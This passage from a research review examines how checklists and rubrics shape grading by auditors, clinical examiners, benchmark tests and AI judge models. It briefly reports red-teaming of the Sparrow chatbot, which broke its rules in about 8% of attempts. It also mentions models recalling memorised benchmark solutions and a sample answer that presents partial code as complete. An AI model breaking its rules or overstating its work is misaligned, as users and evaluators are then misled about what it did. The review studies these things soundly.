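Blocked memory can't easily explain the difference between the aids. If the prompts alone caused the harm, two aids that prompt for only some of the controls should be about equally harmful. Perhaps a program that sets the order of work makes people less inclined to follow up their own ideas, or less able to return to them later. It may also lead people to assume that it covers the whole job.

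Grading software can be restrictive in the same sense. A form that presents criteria one by one and accepts only "yes" or "no" restricts a grader more than a printed list beside the answer. Such forms make verdicts easier to add up and compare, but Seow's result suggests that a rubric's format can lead graders to miss errors outside the checklist even when its criteria stay the same.

### Red flags and fraud

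Fraud checklists contain warning signs, or "red flags", such as managers' bonuses that depend on this year's profit. The auditor checks which signs are present and then judges how likely fraud is. A reminder of the known signs seems unlikely to make that judgement worse.

*Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) describes a 1989 experiment by Karen Pincus in which auditors who had to complete a red-flag questionnaire were less likely to identify a fraud case correctly than auditors who worked without it. In 2004, Stephen Asare and Arnold Wright gave 69 auditors a fraud case, with or without a standard risk checklist, and those with the checklist were also less effective at identifying the fraud.

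These auditors seem to have concentrated on the listed signs and overlooked the others. Researchers who study automated advice would call that an error of omission, in which people fail to act on a problem because the aid did not prompt them.

But a questionnaire can also weaken the effect of the warning signs it does list. Psychologists have found that people make less extreme judgements when relevant information is mixed with irrelevant information, which they call the dilution effect. Karl Hackenbrack showed in 1992 that this effect occurs in auditors' assessments of fraud risk. If a 40-question questionnaire turns up three alarming signs and 37 reassuring answers, an auditor who adds up the evidence should be as alarmed as if there were only the three signs, but one who averages it will be much calmer. With an alarming sign scored as 9 on a ten-point scale and a reassuring answer as 1,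 the average falls from 9 for the three signs alone to 1.6 for the whole questionnaire.

Pincus measured a single overall judgement, as did Asare and Wright, so either explanation fits, though the remedies would differ. An auditor who overlooked an unlisted sign needs a wider search, while one who gave a listed sign too little weight because of the other items might do better with a shorter list.

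### More lenient after ticking the boxes

Auditors use a disclosure checklist to check whether a company's accounts contain every statement that the accounting standards require. The checklist doesn't cover the quality of the accounting behind those statements. Van Rinsum and colleagues wanted to know whether completing one would still affect what auditors thought of the accounting.

The experimenters recruited 55 auditors, who averaged five years of experience, from two Dutch offices of a Big Four firm. Each auditor read two cases about an invented company and rated its accounting from 0 (fully unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable). About half first completed a checklist taken from one that auditors use in practice, with 14 items for one case and 11 for the other. The experimenters wrote the accounts to include every relevant disclosure.

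In one case the company owned a patent with a book value of €12 million, which it had to write down because sales were falling. The patent would have sold for about €11 million, while using it was worth €9 million. Management chose the lower figure and recorded a loss of €3 million, when the higher one would have given a loss of €1 million. The managers had already missed their bonus target, and a bigger loss in a bad year makes later years look better.

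The other case concerned a six-year contract to build a terminal. The company had recorded no profit on it for two years because it could not reliably estimate the outcome. Then, in a year when the company was struggling to meet the terms of a bank loan, management declared the outcome predictable, although costs had exceeded the plan in both earlier years. It recorded revenue of €33.75 million against costs of €22.5 million.

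The experimenters also varied who had hired the auditor. Half the auditors worked for the company's management board, which had prepared the accounts, and half for an independent audit committee. The average ratings were:

| Hired by | Case | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management board | Patent | 3.77 | 6.93 |
| Management board | Terminal | 3.69 | 6.57 |
| Audit committee | Patent | 4.67 | 5.46 |
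| Audit committee | Terminal | 4.67 | 4.92 |

Auditors with the checklist were more lenient in both cases. Across the two kinds of client, their ratings averaged 6.22 for the patent, compared with 4.25 among auditors without the checklist (P = 0.001), and 5.78 for the terminal, compared with 4.21 (P = 0.002). Nearly all of the difference came from auditors working for management, whose ratings were about three points higher with the checklist. The difference was less than one point among auditors working for the audit committee.

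Van Rinsum and colleagues attribute this to an "acceptability bias". People like to reach conclusions that will please whoever they answer to, and a completed checklist gives them a respectable reason to do so. This may be right, but the auditors who worked for management without a checklist were the strictest of the four groups. They also rated the company's accounting as less ethical than did auditors who worked for the committee without one. So the checklist may have removed a healthy suspicion of management as much as it gave auditors an excuse to please it. The groups had only 13 to 15 people each, which makes it hard to draw firmer conclusions. Under either explanation, a checklist could affect a disinterested grader less than one with a stake in the verdict, such as a company grading its own product.

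One checklist item led auditors to the doubtful part of the patent case. It covered whether the company disclosed which of the two values it had used. To tick "yes", an auditor had to find the sentence that revealed management's choice, but did not have to assess that choice. A grading criterion such as "states the dose" would have the same defect, since a grader would have to find the dose but could tick the criterion even if the dose was wrong.

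The auditors' later answers also suggest that they noticed the problem. After sealing the case materials in an envelope, they rated their agreement that the accounting was "slightly aggressive". The four groups averaged between 4.57 and 5.16 on a seven-point scale, and all reported looking at the accounts very critically. Neither measure differed significantly between groups. If those answers are honest, the checklist changed what auditors were willing to accept more than it changed what they saw. They also had a scale on which to record their doubts, so the form did not prevent them from doing so.

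The remaining explanation is the halo effect of a full set of ticks, but it also has a problem. On average, the auditors marked about two of the 14 patent items and nearly three of the 11 terminal items as undisclosed, and the number they marked had no correlation with how acceptable they found the accounting. If ticks were reassuring, auditors who gave fewer should have rated the accounting as less acceptable. This test is weak, because only 27 auditors completed the lists. Working through the list may still have reassured the auditors, whatever the result. Van Rinsum and colleagues suggest that it puts auditors into a "compliance mode", in which they think less critically.

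They also mention dilution, since a list of completed disclosures is irrelevant to whether the accounting is appropriate. But dilution should pull judgements towards the middle of the scale, and the auditors working for management went from below the middle to well above it. Something else must have contributed, unless these auditors considered a point much higher on the scale to be neutral.

A more basic objection is that the cases had no official right answer. The experimenters made them ambiguous on purpose and told the auditors so, which means greater leniency was not necessarily a mistake. In the patent case it comes close to being one, because the relevant accounting standard defines the recoverable amount as the higher of the two values, and management used the lower. Auditors could more reasonably disagree about the terminal case.

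The auditors without a checklist did no other task with the accounts before rating them. Those with one went through the accounts item by item, so they may have become more lenient because they knew the documents better or had spent longer with them. A group that reread the accounts for an unrelated purpose would have helped to settle this.

### When the aids helped

Other experiments found that lists helped auditors. In the same review, van Rinsum and colleagues report that Sarah Bonner, Robert Libby and Mark Nelson improved auditors' probability estimates in 1996 with a checklist that helped the auditors recall what they already knew. James Bierstaker and Jay Thibodeau found in 2006 that auditors with an internal control questionnaire identified more control weaknesses than auditors without one.

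The questionnaire result is compatible with Seow's, despite appearing to contradict it. A questionnaire about controls should help people find weaknesses in the controls it asks about, even if it makes them worse at finding others. The total number of weaknesses found therefore depends on how many of them the prompts cover. With a thorough questionnaire, the gain on prompted items can easily exceed any loss on unprompted ones, so the loss would not be visible in the total.

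Fraud is harder to put on a list. A missing second signature is itself a weakness, but a red flag is only a hint of fraud, and the auditor has to weigh several hints together. In 1997, Martha Eining and two colleagues compared a checklist with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The checklist did not help auditors assess the probability of management fraud, but the expert system helped them tell cases with fraud from cases without it. This is probably because a checklist collects the signs but leaves the auditor to combine them, which is the hard part.

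The content of a decision aid also seems to matter. In 2000, Jordan Lowe and Philip Reckers tested one that made auditors consider the harm that could follow from a favourable opinion, a question they couldn't answer by finding a sentence on the page. It led them to insist on writing down obsolete stock against the client's explicit wishes. This aid made auditors less accommodating, whereas the disclosure checklist made them more so, even though both were added to the same sort of work.

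Checklists did best where an item named the thing to be found or reminded auditors of knowledge they needed for the judgement. They did worst where the verdict concerned something that no item covered or that no single item could settle. Both conditions apply to most rubrics for long answers, which list specific things to look for but produce scores that people treat as a verdict on the whole answer.

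### A missing control and an error on the page

Auditing is closer to grading than car repair is, but finding a missing control still differs from spotting a false statement. Because a missing control leaves nothing on the page, the auditor has to think of it before confirming that the company lacks it, and a list of other controls can keep the auditor from thinking of it.

A wrong dose appears in the text being graded. The grader must still remember the right dose, but the drug's name is an excellent reminder, and it probably helps recall more than any checklist item hinders it. Blocked memory should therefore do less harm when the flaw is a visible error. A grader can still miss the error by skimming the sentence or by reading it only to settle some other criterion, but the memory experiments did not measure how often that happens.

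If an answer about a child's ear infection omits the signs that call for urgent care, and no criterion covers them, the grader is in the same position as an auditor whose checklist doesn't cover a missing control. Seow's results should apply fairly well to human graders in this case. Language models overlook things in their own ways, and part-set cuing in human memory is poor evidence about what a model would miss when grading the answer.

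The aspirin error lies somewhere between the two. The word "aspirin" and the child's age are both on the page, but the danger of combining them is not. The grader has to supply that knowledge, perhaps while checking whether the answer recommends pain relief. Aspirin is a form of pain relief, so the grader reads the sentence containing the error but also has a reason to tick the box and move on.

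## Correct answers the criteria did not foresee, from clinical examinations to code tests

A checklist can also take marks away from a correct answer. Medical educators studied this problem in the 1990s in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a practical test in which candidates go round a series of timed stations. At each one, they interview an actor playing a patient or carry out a procedure while an examiner ticks off what they do.

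### Experienced doctors and their missing ticks

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 residents training in family practice and 14 practising family physicians. Each interviewed two simulated psychiatric patients for 15 minutes. An examiner filled in a checklist of yes-or-no items and gave a global rating of how well the candidate handled the interview overall. The family physicians got the best global ratings but the lowest checklist scores.

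The usual explanation is that beginners collect information first and think about it afterwards, while an experienced doctor suspects something within a minute or two and asks only what would confirm it or rule it out. Suppose a checklist has 20 questions. A student asks 16 and scores 80%. A physician suspects depression after four questions, asks six more to test the idea and rule out anything dangerous, and spends the remaining time explaining the treatment, which gives a score of 50%. If both make the right diagnosis, the physician still scores 30 percentage points lower because they skipped questions they didn't need to ask.

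This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In the 1999 study, candidates gave a diagnosis after two minutes and another at the end, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The main evidence that the physicians did better is therefore the global rating, which came from an examiner who could probably tell a practising doctor from a student by age and manner.

For *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues videotaped groups of the same sizes in two 15-minute interviews and classified every utterance. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. Every group averaged more than one utterance every ten seconds, or at least 90 per interview. At that rate, the students would have asked about 68 questions and the physicians about 60. Sixty questions are enough to cover a long checklist, so if physicians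 miss items on it, they are probably asking different questions.

About a third of what people said was made up of less common types of utterance, such as explanations, summaries and sympathetic remarks, which earn no credit on a checklist that counts questions. But only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups, and Hodges and his colleagues concluded that the signs of expertise were too subtle to be counted.

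Students may also have been better than physicians at taking the exam. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (2023) cites a study in which students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on ratings of broad skills. Physicians who sat their last exam years ago have less reason to tailor their work to a checklist. They would still lose marks for good work, but the cause would be their lack of exam practice rather than their expertise.

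Some missing ticks are fair, however. The checklist gives zero to a doctor who doesn't ask a depressed patient about suicide, whether the doctor had good grounds for thinking the risk was low or forgot to ask.

### What surgeons could see and the total could not

Checklists did better in a test of surgical technique. In 1996, Regehr and colleagues had 53 surgery residents, with one to six years of training, perform simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations. Two surgeons marked each performance: one completed a checklist for the operation and then gave a global rating, and the other gave only a global rating.

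The checklist scores were the least consistent from station to station. Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the same residents come out ahead at every station, was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the rating that followed it and 0.85 for the rating given alone. The checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' years of training, and adding the rating from the same surgeon raised this to 71%. So the checklist scores did reflect experience, unlike those in the psychiatric interviews, but the surgeons could see something that the checklist left out.

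The experiment also tested whether filling in a checklist spoils the overall judgement that follows, and apparently it didn't. Regehr's group found that the checklist made the later rating neither more reliable nor more valid, and there is no sign that it made the rating worse. Surgeons who had just filled in the checklist could still tell how good the operation was, and that information was lost only when the ticks were added up. This may not hold for graders with a client to please, since Van Rinsum's auditors became more lenient after a checklist.

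According to Wood and Pugh, the belief that checklists can't register expertise had become a doctrine by 2019, although it rested mainly on two psychiatry exam stations. They tested it on 27 stations from three sittings of an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) for internal medicine residents in their first four years after medical school. At 13 stations, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training. Only one station showed the predicted pattern, in which ratings rose but checklist scores did not.

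That is good evidence that checklists don't generally miss residents' progress. It is weaker evidence about the family physicians, because fourth-year residents are still in training and may not yet take the shortcuts that come with long practice.

Many medical checklists have also changed since the 1990s. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) describes a final-year exam in which a typical station has 13 items. Some items combine several small actions into a broader category, such as prescribing or decision-making, and the examiner scores these at three levels. Important items carry more points. A candidate who reaches the right prescription by an unusual route could get full credit for such a combined item.

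Homer and his colleagues scored the same exam again with simpler weights. Eight candidates got a different result, which is 3% of the class but equivalent to about 30% of the candidates near the pass mark. Five who had fallen short now met the standard, and three who had met it fell short. The checklist scores were closer to the examiners' overall grades with the original weights than with the simpler ones (P = 0.005). The study didn't compare doctors with different amounts of experience, so it can't show whether the newer design is fairer to experts.

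*Competence by Design* reports that some examining bodies have moved practical specialty examinations for senior candidates from checklists to global ratings, which reward thoughtful answers. It suggests that completeness may be a better goal for junior learners.

### Why no list is long enough

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that grading by preset criteria is itself the problem whenever a task has no single best answer, such as an essay, a design or a clinical consultation. A marker responds to whatever stands out in the work, and nobody can list all of that before the work exists.

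Lists of criteria for written work usually have between 6 and 12 entries. Sadler collected more than 50 different criteria from published lists and could have found more. Any list of a practical length therefore leaves out most of what can make an essay good, and some essays will be good because of something the list omits.

A marker who hands out criteria in advance is in effect promising that nothing else will count. If an essay is excellent for a reason that isn't in the criteria, the marker can't reward it without breaking that promise, or explain the problem to the student without admitting that the criteria are inadequate.

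Adding up the scores is also a problem because it treats each quality as if it were worth the same in every essay. A very plain style might weaken a travel essay but be right for a piece that reports something terrible. Two qualities might also matter more, or less, together than they do separately, and six criteria already make 15 pairs. Addition prevents a marker from deciding that an essay is so original that its untidy references hardly matter. Sadler doesn't think more criteria would help, since the more finely one divides a judgement, the harder it is to put back together.

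He proposes a demanding test of whether a list is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or invent an outstanding work that fails to excel on some criterion, or a poor work that does well on all of them, as the aspirin answer does.

According to Sadler, many markers form an overall view of the work, see that the criteria produce a different grade, and adjust the scores until the total matches the grade they think it deserves. They tend not to talk about this because it looks like fudging. Sadler learned of these habits in conversations with academics and didn't count how often they occur.

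This lack of data is common among critics of rubrics. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 27 publications that criticise rubrics and found that the evidence was, with a few exceptions, "neither direct nor strong". Several critics relied on anecdotes or their own experience. This is a fair objection to claims about the size of the problem, but not to Sadler's claim that it exists, because a rubric fails his test if it gives even one brilliant essay a poor score.

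If markers do quietly correct their scores, the lists have probably done less harm in universities than the argument implies. A lecturer impressed by an essay can raise three of its scores slightly, but a program that adds up a judge model's separate verdicts can't. A rubric may therefore be more rigid when a program applies it than when a lecturer does.

### What markers lose without a list

Sadler accepts that criteria serve a purpose. Students deserve to know in advance how markers will judge their work, and it seems unfair to judge two answers to the same question on different grounds. Without shared criteria, a student's grade can also depend heavily on the marker.

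*Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) reviews a century of research on how consistently teachers mark. In 1912, Starch and Elliott sent the same two English papers to 142 teachers, whose marks ranged from 60 to 97 out of 100 on one paper and from 50 to 97 on the other. Almost a hundred years later, a researcher repeated the exercise with teachers specially trained in assessing writing, and the marks still ranged from 50 to 93. In a 1930 study, 61 teachers marked the same history and geography work twice, 11 weeks apart, and on most assignments only about a quarter of them gave the same mark both times.

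Jönsson and Balan then ran an experiment with 24 teachers, who graded the writing of four 12-year-olds learning English. One group graded each of four assignments as it came in, then used those grades to decide on an overall grade. The other group saw all the work at once and gave only an overall grade. Teachers in the first group agreed 66% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.60. Those in the second group agreed 46% of the time, with a kappa of 0.41. Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021), in *Analytic or holistic*, repeated the comparison with 74 teachers and again found more agreement among those who graded in parts, although the difference was significant in English but not in mathematics.

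These experiments support dividing the work into smaller judgements, but both groups had grading criteria, so they don't show what happens when markers have none. In the larger study, the teachers who gave one overall grade mentioned the criteria more often when they explained their decisions. The others often just cited the grades they had already given.

A more recent comparison found no significant difference between overall scores and scores built from parts. Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, had two assessors mark each undergraduate essay, over four years. Every assessor gave both kinds of score. Experienced assessors came closer to the final grade than inexperienced ones, whichever method they used. But because the same person gave both scores, the two would also be similar if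 markers adjust the parts to match the whole, as Sadler says they do.

Having a list doesn't guarantee that markers will agree, either. *What Is a Rubric?* quotes a review by Jonsson and Svingby that concluded rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when markers also get training or sample answers. According to Jönsson and Balan, the same review found that most of the assessments it covered still fell below the usual threshold for reliability. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training*, eight raters watched videos of 22 residents and agreed poorly on the checklist. Their agreement was 0.30 on whether the residents' actions were correct and 0.39 on whether they were timely, where 1 is perfect agreement.

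In ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), the education researcher James Popham observes that detailed, constraining rules generally make markers agree more. But more specific criteria are also more rigid. Popham complains that rubrics often tie their criteria to the details of one task, and that teachers can come to treat one multistep solution as if it were the skill itself. If a criterion says "solves the equation by completing the square", two markers will rarely disagree about whether a student did so, but both will give no marks to a student who solved it correctly by another method.

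### Tests that reject working code

Sadler excludes one kind of open-ended work from his argument. In some technical fields, people can solve a problem however they like, and an examiner can measure whether the solution works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases. If nothing else matters, those criteria fully define quality. Software seems an ideal example because a program can run the code and check what it does.

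SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. For each problem, a model gets the project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and writes a change. The benchmark then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The project's programmers wrote those tests for their own solution, but every other solution has to pass them too.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, which it had chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that the description left open. Suppose a user reports that a program accepts 31 February as a date. A programmer fixes this by adding a check to the code that reads dates. But the hidden tests call a new function named "validate_date",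 which the original programmers wrote for their own fix and which wasn't in the report. The tests fail because the programmer's code doesn't have that function.

In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. Wide tests are also unfair, but a solution that fails one lacks something the original had, and only narrow tests reject a solution for doing the same job in a different way.

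The audited problems are unrepresentative of the benchmark, because faulty tests are one reason models fail problems. The percentages correspond to 82 faulty problems, 49 of them with narrow tests. Unless the auditors were too harsh, at least about 16% of the 500 problems are faulty and at least about 10% have narrow tests. These minimums assume that all the problems outside the audit are sound.

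OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This makes narrow tests a worse measure of skill, because a model that remembers the original solution may also remember the function name and pass, while a model that works out its own solution fails.

In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, are broken. A task can be broken because its tests are too narrow, its description is misleading, or its tests accept wrong code, so the 30% does not measure how often the benchmark rejects correct solutions.

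### Right answers in the wrong notation

Checkers for mathematics usually compare a model's final answer with a stored one and ignore the working. A correct answer can therefore fail because of its notation, though not because of its method. If the stored answer is 1/2, a checker that compares characters will reject 0.5. Better checkers convert both answers into algebraic expressions and test whether they are equal, but they can still reject a correct answer that is written in words or includes a unit.

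In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a checker of this type on a large collection of mathematics problems and report that it failed to recognise a correct answer in over 38% of the model responses they examined. These errors concern the form of the answer, not the reasoning, so they are fairly easy to repair. Xu's group had a small language model recheck answers that the rules had rejected.

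Proofs are harder to check because there is no final answer to compare. The grader must either follow a marking scheme or judge whether the argument works as a whole. For example, an examiner asks students to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive whole number n. The examiner expects a proof by induction, in which the student checks the claim for n = 1 and then shows that if it holds for some number k, it also holds for k + 1. The examiner writes a seven-point marking scheme.

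One student gives a complete proof without induction. She factors n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 6.

Another student uses induction and correctly finds that the expression for k + 1 equals (k³ − k) + 3k(k + 1). He then says that 3k(k + 1) is divisible by 6 "because it is a multiple of 3". This reason is not enough, since 9 is a multiple of 3 but is not divisible by 6. He needed to add that k(k + 1) is always even.

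| What the scheme requires | Points | Factorisation, complete | Induction, with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks n = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Assumes the claim for n = k | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Writes the next case as (k³ − k) + 3k(k + 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Shows that 3k(k + 1) is divisible by 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 0 | 5 |

A grader who applies the scheme literally gives the incomplete proof by induction five points and the complete proof by factorisation none. A competent grader with no scheme would give the factorisation seven points and the induction perhaps five. But that grader has to understand and check an unexpected argument unaided, and two such graders may disagree. One might deduct a point because the student didn't explain why one of three consecutive numbers must be a multiple of 3, while the other might think this too obvious to mention.

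The examiner could try to rewrite the criteria so that they don't depend on a method, as the *Rubricon* procedure does when a criterion would fail a valid alternative. This is hard. "Shows that the expression is divisible by 2" and "shows that it is divisible by 3" look neutral, but a correct induction can prove divisibility by 6 directly, without mentioning 2 or 3 separately. Only a criterion like "every step follows and the steps establish the claim" is certain to fit every valid proof. To apply it, the grader has to judge the whole proof, which the marking scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

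The examiner could instead write a separate scheme for each known method. That works for a familiar theorem, but a student who finds a new proof would get no credit.

### A model answer as a hidden list

Developers often give a judge model one correct answer as a reference and ask it to compare other answers with it. The reference contains no criteria, but the judge may treat everything in it as a requirement. This should be more likely to do harm when many different answers would be correct.

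Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this by changing only what a judge could see. For news summaries, showing the judge the source article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors. Also showing it a correct reference summary erased 82% of that gain. If the article had raised precision from 40% to 60%, for instance, the reference would have lowered it to about 44%. References did help on questions with a single right answer.

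The reference was also a poor substitute for the article. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. A judge given only the reference scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 of a judge given neither the reference nor the article.

The judge probably treated differences from the reference as errors. Two accurate summaries of an article about a new bridge might include different details, one giving the cost and the other the opening date. A judge who has just read the first as the reference may fault the second for omitting the cost. The same habit does no harm when a question has only one right answer, because any difference in substance from the reference is then an error.

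But extra text can also confuse a judge even when it doesn't serve as a model answer. In the same study, a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Some of the damage from the reference summary may have come from this kind of confusion. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar's group derived from its theory also failed, so the measurements deserve more trust than any explanation of them.

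Written requirements had the opposite effect to the reference summary. In an experiment that varied four kinds of input, telling the judge what the answer had to do reduced false complaints the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. A requirement such as "use only figures from the article" excludes bad summaries without favouring any particular good one. A sample summary also has a particular length, order and choice of details, with no indication of which matter.

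## Criteria given to people and models who grade language model answers, 2022 to 2026

When developers first used human feedback to train language models, they mostly showed a rater two answers and asked which was better. A rater could prefer an answer for any reason, including one the developers had never thought of. But the developers learned only which answer had won. They later gave raters explicit rules and lists of error types, and then gave similar lists to models that grade answers. Chen and colleagues describe this change as a response to the main weakness of overall verdicts, which is that they don't show why an answer succeeded or failed.

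### Rules and error types for human raters

DeepMind's Sparrow, from 2022, is an early example of a chatbot rated against explicit rules. Its developers wrote 23 rules, including bans on making threats and on pretending to be human. In one task, a rater received a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had. The trained chatbot broke the rules in about 8% of these attempts. In a separate task, raters chose the answer they preferred. A rater trying to provoke a threat may not care about a wrong date, but the second task let raters penalise that error.

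Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used error types instead of rules, asking crowdworkers to mark whether an answer contained errors such as factual mistakes and contradictions. Comparing these marks with overall quality scores showed that the overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors, which is a good reason to ask about them separately. But the crowdworkers were also worse at spotting factual errors in confidently worded answers, even though factual error was on their list. Neither this study nor the Sparrow project measured whether raters with a list missed more of the errors outside it.

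More recent projects tell people to ignore everything outside the checklist. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built a test for judge models from 2,458 items, each pairing a long model output with one criterion. Two groups of people labelled every item. Their instructions were to decide whether the output met the criterion, not how good it was overall, and to add no requirements of their own. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

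That agreement is very good, probably in part because the instructions exclude much of what people disagree about. Under these instructions, annotators who notice some other flaw, such as an invented source, have nowhere to record it.

### Criteria that change during grading

In 2024, Shankar and colleagues studied people using EvalGen, a tool that helps them write criteria for a model's outputs and grade examples. As they graded, users thought of new criteria and reinterpreted existing ones, which Shankar's group called "criteria drift". People need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, describe the finding as criteria emerging through interaction with the outputs.

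Suppose a developer wants a model to summarise customer complaints. She requires each summary to name the product, state what the customer wants, and be under 50 words. The twentieth summary meets all three criteria, but it changes "the kettle gave me a shock" to "the kettle surprised the customer". She adds a criterion that summaries must preserve reports of danger, but she has already graded the first nineteen without it.

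The developer's list was incomplete for a different reason from the diagram in the fault-tree experiments. The garage mechanics knew about the causes missing from their diagram but failed to allow for them. The developer didn't know that the model would make this mistake, so a better memory or more careful thought might not have helped. Her list will also go out of date, since a new model may make new mistakes.

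Shankar's study was small and qualitative, so it can't show how many flaws a list written beforehand will miss. There are also good reasons to write the list first. If criteria change halfway through, the early and late scores mean different things, and someone who has seen the answers may tailor the list to a favourite. People writing the list beforehand can at least anticipate familiar mistakes. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,593 human-written criteria for 101 research questions, including negative criteria for likely pitfalls such as false statements and digressions.

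### Lists written by models

Developers now often have a model write the criteria as well as apply them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much is lost when a model writes the criteria. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already picked the better one. For each question, two annotators separately wrote lists of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined the lists. Most of the final lists have four to six criteria.

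Judge models had to pick the better answer in each pair. They did this with no list, with a list that a model had written, and with the human-written list. The percentages of correct choices were:

| Judge | No list | Model-written list | Human-written list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
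| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Without a list, two of the judges did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because Zhang and colleagues had looked for pairs in which the worse answer made the better impression, for instance by being at least one and a half times as long or more neatly formatted. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how judges do on ordinary answers, and the choice of pairs puts a judge with no list at a disadvantage.

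Even so, every judge did better with a model-written list than with none, by between 1.6 and 19 points. This is evidence against the strongest worry about checklists, that an incomplete list does more harm than good. But an overall gain can hide areas where the list doesn't help. On about 80 pairs that tested safety, DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly about as often with the model-written list (25 times) as with no list (27 times), compared with 76 times with the human-written list.

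The human-written lists were better than the model-written ones by 22 to 28 points. Their length did not explain the gap. When Zhang's group cut the human lists to two randomly chosen criteria, Gemini-3-Flash still chose correctly 75.4% of the time, far more often than with a full model-written list. Having the model write more lists for each question made hardly any difference.

Zhang and colleagues also measured rubric recall, the share of the human criteria that appeared in the model-written lists. Recall across five methods ranged from 26.3% to 53.8%, and CheckEval had the highest. CheckEval's lists averaged 14.6 criteria, of which 68.7% matched nothing in the human list. So if the human list has five criteria, CheckEval's list typically includes two or three of them and about ten others.

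Zhang's group calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems harsh. The annotators deliberately kept to essential requirements, so even a sensible extra criterion would count as a hallucination. The missing criteria are more worrying, because the human lists were short and the reviewer had already removed anything that seemed inessential.

Models do better when the criteria are general. In the experiments by Siro and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote five or six criteria for each of four sets of texts, and at least 80% of its distinct criteria matched a human one. But many of these were broad headings such as coherence and fluency, which are easy to think of. The measure also doesn't count the human criteria that GPT-4o missed.

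Using the right criteria didn't guarantee a good judgement. When model judges applied human-written criteria, their scores correlated with people's scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for conversations, but at less than 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers, which a grader needs to know the facts to assess.

### An impossible request

One RubricBench question asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, which uses a different query language. The user wants the code to "handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written list of criteria required the answer to admit this, say which queries it supports, and provide code for those. The model-written list was written as if the request were realistic, and it also required a specific software library and programming pattern that the user hadn't mentioned.

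One of the two answers was a partial converter presented as complete. The other explained that full conversion was infeasible and offered code for a limited set of queries. Using the model-written list, the judge accepted the first answer and rejected the second as incomplete. It missed the first answer's false claim because no criterion covered whether the task was possible.

The same thing happened when a user asked about the savings on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. One answer asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3% and did the arithmetic. The model-written list had criteria for the arithmetic, so the answer with the invented rate passed and the one that asked for the rate failed.

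These are two chosen examples, but Zhang and colleagues also rated a sample of criteria for rigidity and necessity. They found 13.7% of the model-written criteria very rigid but hardly necessary, compared with 8.4% of the human-written ones. Such criteria are the most likely to make a grader reject a correct answer because of its form.

RubricBench is strong evidence that model-written lists are incomplete. It is weaker evidence that lists narrow what a judge notices, because it reports how often the judge chose correctly, not which flaws it found. Zhang and colleagues could probably test this more directly with their existing data. They could select the pairs where the model-written list omits the decisive human criterion, and check whether judges did worse on those pairs with the list than without it.

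### Criteria that a model finds and then discards

A list can lack a criterion because nobody thought of it or because somebody cut it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, separated these causes in legal due diligence, which includes the checks a company makes before it buys another company or signs a large contract. They had a model search the documents in five ways, such as going through the contracts clause by clause or following each named company or person from document to document. For each of four test tasks, the model proposed 336 to 478 criteria. Senior practitioners had written 58 to 73 criteria for the same tasks, and the model's proposals covered 87.6% of them.

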